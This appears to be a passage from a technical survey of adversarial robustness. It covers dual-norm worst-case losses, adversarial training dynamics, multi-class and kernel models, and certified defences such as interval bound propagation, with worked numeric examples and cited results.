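The new rate is faster than the 1/√(log t) rate of Li and colleagues, but it is still extremely slow. It equals 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

No better rate is possible in general. Feng and Paudice give an example with two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and ε = 1/4. When both weights are positive, the worst attack moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The robust maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), but training on the second point keeps increasing the second weight. The first weight grows like 4 log t and the second like 4 log(log t), so the second becomes negligible relative to the first only very slowly. In practice training stops long before this limit, so the limiting direction may be a poor guide to the weights a user gets.

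Without an attack, if the step size grows in proportion to the planned number of steps T, the loss first goes up and down, then falls steadily, and ends at roughly 1/T² instead of 1/T. Feng and Paudice show that no such guarantee is possible under an l-infinity attack by constructing datasets on which the loss stays a fixed distance from its minimum. For ε below 2 and T above 64/ε, the loss on such a dataset after T steps is at least log(1 + ε/192), whatever the step size.

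The dataset has one example with label +1. Its first input is 2, and it has 16T⁴ further inputs of 1/(4T²) each. These small inputs are below ε, so the adversary can give each one the opposite sign to its weight. Each step then pushes these weights back toward zero, and they keep jumping across it. With large steps, these jumps together raise ‖w‖₁ so much that the attack outweighs the progress on the first weight, while with small steps the first weight hasn't grown enough by step T.

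If training under attack continues forever on this dataset, the loss goes to zero but rises infinitely often along the way. Without an attack, the loss eventually stops rising.

The construction rules out a guarantee for all datasets, but it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. For ε = 0.5, the lower bound on the loss is 0.0026, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. The smallest number of steps the theorem covers is then 129, which requires more than four billion inputs.

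Most of the paper's experiments use neural networks and don't test its theorems on logistic regression, which it only illustrates. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on 1,000 images from four classes of CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the network's parameters. Gradient descent with step size η is sure to lower the loss only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. In standard training the sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and oscillated around it. In adversarial training it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. Random perturbations of the images didn't produce this decline, so it wasn't simply due to the inputs changing at every step. The decline also appeared with l2 attacks, a stronger multi-step attack and a second image dataset.

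### Alternating between attacking and refitting

The jumping weights cause a worse problem if a complete refit, rather than a single gradient step, follows each attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse a procedure that repeatedly perturbs every example in the worst way for the current classifier, then trains a new classifier to optimality on the perturbed examples. They use the hinge loss plus a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖₂², and unlimited data.

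Given the label, the features are independent, and feature j has mean μⱼ for label +1 and −μⱼ for label −1. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μⱼ| is at most ε. Their first theorem is that if the weight on a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive in the next.

Suppose a single feature has μ = 0.3, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 10. If the feature is bounded and all margins stay below 1, the hinge loss is linear and the optimal weight is the mean of yx divided by 10.

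| Round | Attack on a positive example | Mean of yx after the attack | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

From here the weight alternates between 0.08 and −0.02 for ever. Starting from the robust classifier doesn't help. With a weight of zero the attack formula gives no perturbation, as in round 1, and the cycle begins again. The closed-form loss has no such trouble. For this feature it is

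1 − 0.3w + 0.5|w| + 5w²

which has its only minimum at w = 0.

The failure also occurs when the data include a useful robust feature. Balcan and colleagues consider one feature that equals the label with probability p and its negative otherwise, along with many weak features whose means are below ε/2. This resembles the example of Tsipras and colleagues, except that the weak features need not be Gaussian. If the weak features have bounded variances, and if their number and λ are large enough, the weights never converge. The refitted classifier keeps relying on the weak features because together they predict the label well.

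The two moves can be seen as a game between the attacker and the learner. Balcan and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by deviating alone, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on every non-robust feature. In the example, the attacker moves the feature by only 0.3, which makes its mean zero and leaves it useless to the learner. Moving it further would gain the attacker nothing, because its weight is zero. The alternating procedure never produces this attack because it always uses either the full budget of 0.5 or no perturbation. Minimising the closed-form loss directly, however, also gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

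Balcan and colleagues tested the alternating method and direct minimisation on 10,000 synthetic training examples and 1,000 test examples. The alternating method's weights kept fluctuating, while direct minimisation was more stable. The alternating method classified every unchanged test example correctly but had zero robust accuracy. This may be because the attack pushes a weak feature's mean further from zero in the rounds that give the feature its correct sign, so the positive weights are larger than the negative ones, as in the table.

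The result is a reason to avoid refitting too completely between attacks, but it doesn't show that adversarial training itself fails on linear models. In the one-feature example, each refit equals one gradient step of size 1/λ = 0.1 on the closed-form loss. With steps of 0.01, the weight still jumps across zero, but it stays within 0.008 of zero once it gets close.

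## Up to 2026: where the closed form stops being exact

The shift ε‖w‖₁ assumes that the adversary can change every coordinate of the input by the full ε, and that the loss depends on a single output that is linear in the input. Real models often break one of these assumptions, and depending on which one, the dual norm may still give an exact answer or only a bound or an approximation.

### Inputs with a limited range

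Pixel brightness can't go below 0 or above 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, work out the smallest successful attack under this constraint. The coordinates still don't compete for an l-infinity budget, so the adversary moves each one as far as it can in the harmful direction. To lower the output, it decreases inputs with positive weights and increases inputs with negative weights. The largest possible drop is

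(sum over wⱼ > 0 of wⱼ min(ε, xⱼ)) + (sum over wⱼ < 0 of |wⱼ| min(ε, 1 − xⱼ))

Each |wⱼ| is now multiplied by ε or by the room left in that coordinate, whichever is smaller. For the earlier weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and input (0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9), every coordinate has enough room when ε = 0.1, so the shift is still 0.45. With ε = 0.4, an attack that lowers the output can raise the second input by only 0.3 and lower the third by only 0.2, so the output drops by 1.6 instead of 1.8. An attack that raises the output still has enough room in every coordinate and achieves the full 1.8. The shift therefore depends on the example and on the direction of the attack.

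The new formula is exact, and ε‖w‖₁ is an upper bound on it. The bound is loose for images like the MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, because a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker. If the harmful direction is unrelated to a pixel's value, about half the pixels can't move in that direction, and the true shift is about half of ε‖w‖₁.

Training stays convex for any convex loss of the output, because the set of allowed perturbations doesn't depend on w, so the worst-case loss is a maximum of functions that are convex in w.

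As ε grows, the coordinates reach 0 or 1 one by one. Hein and Andriushchenko sort them by how far each can move before it does, which gives the smallest successful ε in about d log d operations. Sometimes no ε is large enough. If the four-weight model had a constant term of 1.1, its output on this input would be 2.0, and no input between 0 and 1 would bring that output below 0.1, even though the unclipped formula would put the decision boundary at a distance of 2.0/4.5 = 0.44.

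Clipping the usual worst perturbation to the valid pixel range leaves part of an l2 budget unused. The best attack uses that part on the pixels that still have room to change.

### More than one kind of attack

If the adversary can choose, for each input, either an l-infinity perturbation of size ε∞ or an l1 perturbation of size ε₁, the largest shift for a linear model is exactly the larger of the two separate shifts, ε∞‖w‖₁ and ε₁‖w‖∞.

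Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ask whether mixing the attacks helps the adversary. Their mixed attack spends a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. It shifts the output by at most βε∞‖w‖₁ + (1 − β)ε₁‖w‖∞, a weighted average of the separate shifts, so it can't beat the larger one. (An adversary who could spend both budgets in full would achieve their sum.)

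Defending against both attacks may still be impossible. Tramèr and Boneh use the example from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03, the dual norms give these errors.

| Classifier | Error, l-infinity budget 0.06 | Error, l1 budget 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
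| Weak features, equal weights | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The l1 adversary can reverse the strong feature, but it moves the average of the weak ones by only 0.0002. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, linear or not, can get the average error below 50%, which is also the error of a classifier that always outputs +1.

The result on mixing doesn't extend to rotations. A rotation moves pixel values around, so the changes it can make depend on the image, and no norm describes them. In the same example, mixing rotations with l-infinity noise is strictly stronger than either attack alone, even against some linear classifiers. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved much like linear models in both respects. Mixing lp attacks didn't help the adversary, but mixing noise with rotations did.

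### Several classes

A linear classifier for K classes has a weight vector for each class and predicts the class k with the largest wₖ·x. An attack turns the true class y into class j by making (w_y − w_j)·x negative. This is the two-class problem with w_y − w_j as the weights, so the prediction is safe exactly when

(w_y − w_j)·x − ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁ > 0 for every other class j

Hein and Andriushchenko express the same condition as a distance, which is the smallest value of (w_y − w_j)·x/‖w_y − w_j‖₁ over the other classes j. The robust error of a linear classifier can therefore be computed exactly for any number of classes.

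The worst-case loss is harder. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss,

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)), with mⱼ = (w_y − w_j)·x for each wrong class j

which is the logistic loss when K = 2. It is convex in δ, so its maximum over the l-infinity box lies at a corner, but the box has 2^d corners and different classes may favour different ones. The loss depends on δ only through the K − 1 margins, which rules out most corners. With three classes, it is enough to check 2d of them. With ten classes and 784 pixels, about 7 × 10¹⁸ remain.

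A simple upper bound on the worst-case loss lowers every margin by its own worst shift, as if the adversary could attack each class separately. Suppose two wrong classes have weight differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), the input is (0.5, 0) and ε = 0.2. Both margins are 0.5, and an attack can lower either one to 0.1. But the two attacks need opposite changes to the input's second coordinate, so lowering one margin to 0.1 leaves the other at 0.5.

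| | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.79 |
| Exact worst case | 0.92 |
| Bound from separate margins | 1.03 |

The prediction is safe in this example because neither margin can reach zero. The bound on the loss is loose even though the test for misclassification is exact. A hinge loss that counts only the highest-scoring wrong class makes the bound exact, because the adversary can solve one linear problem per class and keep the result with the largest loss.

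### Kernel machines

A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). A common choice of K is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²). The model is linear in a possibly infinite list of features φ(x), but not in x.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb the features directly, by any vector of length at most r. The argument for linear regression then carries over, and the worst-case squared loss is exactly

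(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the model's weight vector in feature space.

A real attacker changes x. As x moves around a small ball, φ(x) moves along a curved surface, and most points near φ(x) in feature space are not the features of any input. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the loss from every input change that moves the features by at most r. For the Gaussian kernel, these are the changes with

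‖δ‖₂² ≤ (1/γ) log(2/(2 − r²))

The paper's table has r where the algebra gives r². An l-infinity perturbation can have Euclidean length ε√d, so r may need to be large to cover an l-infinity attack.

A model with one input shows how loose the bound can be. Let f(x) = exp(−x²), which has ‖f‖ = 1, and suppose the attacker can move x by 0.1 from the peak at x = 0. This lowers the output by 0.010, from 1 to 0.990. The features move by 0.141, so the bound allows a change of 0.141, about 14 times the actual change. The first-order gradient rule underestimates the change, predicting zero because the slope at the peak is zero.

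The feature-space problem is still useful because it is easy to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues do so by repeated kernel ridge regressions, much as they did for linear models. They also show that a good r shrinks as 1/√n and doesn't depend on the noise level. In their experiments, training with this default r often did about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, keep the attack in input space and approximate the loss instead. They replace each example's loss by its first-order expansion, whose worst case under an l-infinity attack involves the l1 norm of the gradient. The slope of the logistic loss is never more than 1 in size, so for two classes they train on

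Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁]

plus a penalty on ‖f‖². This objective is convex in f. If f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere and the objective reduces to l1 weight decay, which is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. For a curved f, it bounds only the linearised loss. At the peak in the example above, the gradient penalty is zero although the attack does some damage.

Their experiments suggest that kernel machines can resist attacks well even without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 40/255.

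| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| Small convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | 12.5% |

Only the kernel machine with the logistic loss beat the two networks. The other two kernel machines use the same kernel and did worse than both networks, so the kernel alone can't explain the result. The logistic model also had lower accuracy on unchanged images than almost all the others. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network held up better under l-infinity attacks than the kernel machines. The robustness figures come from running attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

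### Random features

A random features model is a network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derive this model's exact robust error for regression under l2 attacks, in the limit where the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units N grow in proportion.

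The model is non-linear, but in this limit an attack has a closed form. A perturbation of bounded Euclidean length changes the input of a typical hidden unit by an amount of order 1/√d, too little for the unit's curvature to matter. The gradient rule, which is approximate for a small network, should therefore become exact as the network grows. Hassani and Javanmard then show that the features behave like Gaussian features with the same correlations, and apply the Gaussian min-max theorem described earlier.

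Without an attack, the error peaks at N/n = 1 and is lowest for an infinitely wide model. But under adversarial training with noiseless targets, three examples per input and ε up to 0.5, robust error was lowest at a finite width with N above n, and adding hidden units beyond that increased it. For ε of 1 or more, the trained model had a higher robust error at every width than a model that always predicts zero. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples matched the formulas.

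Yadav and colleagues question whether this matters in practice, because in their experiments Gaussian random features classifiers became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. They suggest the theory is pessimistic because it assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. The two results are compatible, since Hassani and Javanmard studied regression models after adversarial training, while Yadav and colleagues tested classifiers after ordinary training.

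### Certificates for neural networks

For a trained network, the dual norm can still *certify* a prediction, meaning prove that no allowed perturbation changes it. Hein and Andriushchenko described their 2017 guarantee as the first of this kind for individual inputs. Let g be the difference between the output for the predicted class and the output for some other class. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the change in g is the average of ∇g·δ, and by Hölder's inequality this is never more than ‖δ‖∞ times the largest l1 norm of the gradient on the way. So the prediction can't change to that class if

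‖δ‖∞ < g(x)/(largest ‖∇g‖₁ within distance R of x)

and ‖δ‖∞ is at most R. The first-order rule uses the gradient at x alone, which makes it an approximation. Taking the largest gradient in the neighbourhood turns it into a guarantee. For a linear model the gradient is constant, and the guarantee is the exact distance to the boundary.

The hard part is bounding the gradient over a whole neighbourhood. Hein and Andriushchenko did so for l2 attacks on networks with one hidden layer, and their local bounds gave guarantees up to eight times better than those from a single bound for all inputs. Their proof required a differentiable network, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to any classifier whose outputs change at a bounded rate, including ReLU networks.

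In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) bound the hidden units instead of the gradient. The input to a first-layer unit is linear in x, so it ranges over exactly ±ε times the l1 norm of the unit's weights around its unperturbed value. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is linear on it and the relaxation introduces no error there. If the range runs from −1 to 1, Wong and Kolter allow any output between the ReLU curve and the straight line joining its ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5.

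Finding the worst case of the relaxed network is a linear program. Its dual gives a lower bound on the margin in a single backward pass. The bound contains the term −ε‖v‖₁, where v is a weight vector carried back from the output to the input. If the attack is bounded in a different norm, the dual of that norm replaces the l1 norm. If no unit's input range includes zero, the network is linear over the box and the bound is exact. Wong and Kolter used this method to train an MNIST classifier with a proven worst-case error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

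Later methods mostly use a cruder calculation, interval bound propagation. It computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, and each layer multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights. In the first layer, each unit's half-width is again ε times the l1 norm of its weights. After that, the method treats the units as if an adversary could move each one independently. For example, if two hidden units both equal x₁ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but for ε = 0.1 the method gives a range of ±0.2. Yet networks trained on these loose bounds are easier to certify than networks trained on tighter ones. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth.

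Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report some of the best current results. They train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student network of the same design to match the teacher's predictions while keeping its own interval bounds tight. The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Network and budget | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
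|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Attacks on the teachers don't necessarily succeed, despite the zeros. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten images, and it couldn't prove any of them safe. A network has to be trained to be certifiable, and at 8/255 that training lowers ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points.

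Progress at that budget is slow. Plain interval training, a method from 2018, certifies 35.3%, only half a point less than the student. SortNet, which replaces ReLU units with units whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, reaches 40.4%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled and that older methods become competitive when properly tuned. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images, which inflates the published figures. Every method they tried did worse when tuned on separate images.

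Exact verification is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks. For two-layer networks, Maurya and colleagues write the adversary's objective as a difference of two convex functions and apply a standard algorithm for such problems. In general, this algorithm guarantees only a point where small changes don't improve the objective, although they describe its solution as globally optimal. Such a point gives an attack, and therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but not a certificate.

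Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain certificates, by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote among the predictions. It works best against l2 attacks. A certificate of l2 radius 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, covers an l-infinity budget of only 1/√3072, or about 0.018. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for such certificates but acknowledges that their l-infinity radii are inherently small.

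### Classifiers without parameters

The last step away from linear models is to drop the weights altogether and allow any division of the input space into two classes. There is then no vector whose norm one could take. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on an earlier result that adversarial training is still equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty. For the error count, the equivalence is exact:

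robust error = standard error + ε × adversarial total variation

The adversarial total variation is therefore the boundary error defined earlier, divided by ε. An attack can flip correct predictions only in a strip along the decision boundary, and the strip's width is proportional to ε. Dividing by ε gives the boundary's length (or area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data. A boundary that winds between individual training points is long, so it has a high penalty.

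The width of the strip also depends on the dual norm. Near a straight boundary w·x = 0 in the plane, an l-infinity attack can flip points up to a Euclidean distance of ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ away. This distance is ε for a vertical or horizontal boundary and 1.41ε for a diagonal one, so the strip along a diagonal boundary has 1.41 times as much area per unit of length. With a Euclidean ball, the strip is equally wide whatever the boundary's direction.

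Bungert and Schmitt contribute a dual formula for the penalty. A dual norm is the maximum of w·δ, which is linear in w, over all allowed δ. They express the total variation similarly, replacing the single perturbation with a *random walk*, a rule that assigns to each point x a probability distribution over the points within ε of x. The largest value of a continuous function within ε of x equals its largest average over such distributions. The total variation is therefore the maximum, over pairs of random walks (one for each class), of an expression that is linear in the classifier. The maximizing random walk moves each example to the point within ε where the classifier does worst.

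Some random walk always attains this maximum for continuous functions, but for classifiers that jump between classes, the corresponding maximum can usually only be approached. The formula also identifies the subgradients of the penalty, which an optimiser needs because the penalty has kinks. Standard adversarial training takes the gradient at whichever attack it has found, and Bungert and Schmitt point out that this is justified only if the worst attack is unique. They present their result as a first step towards treating the problem rigorously, and suggest using methods developed for a similar penalty in image denoising.
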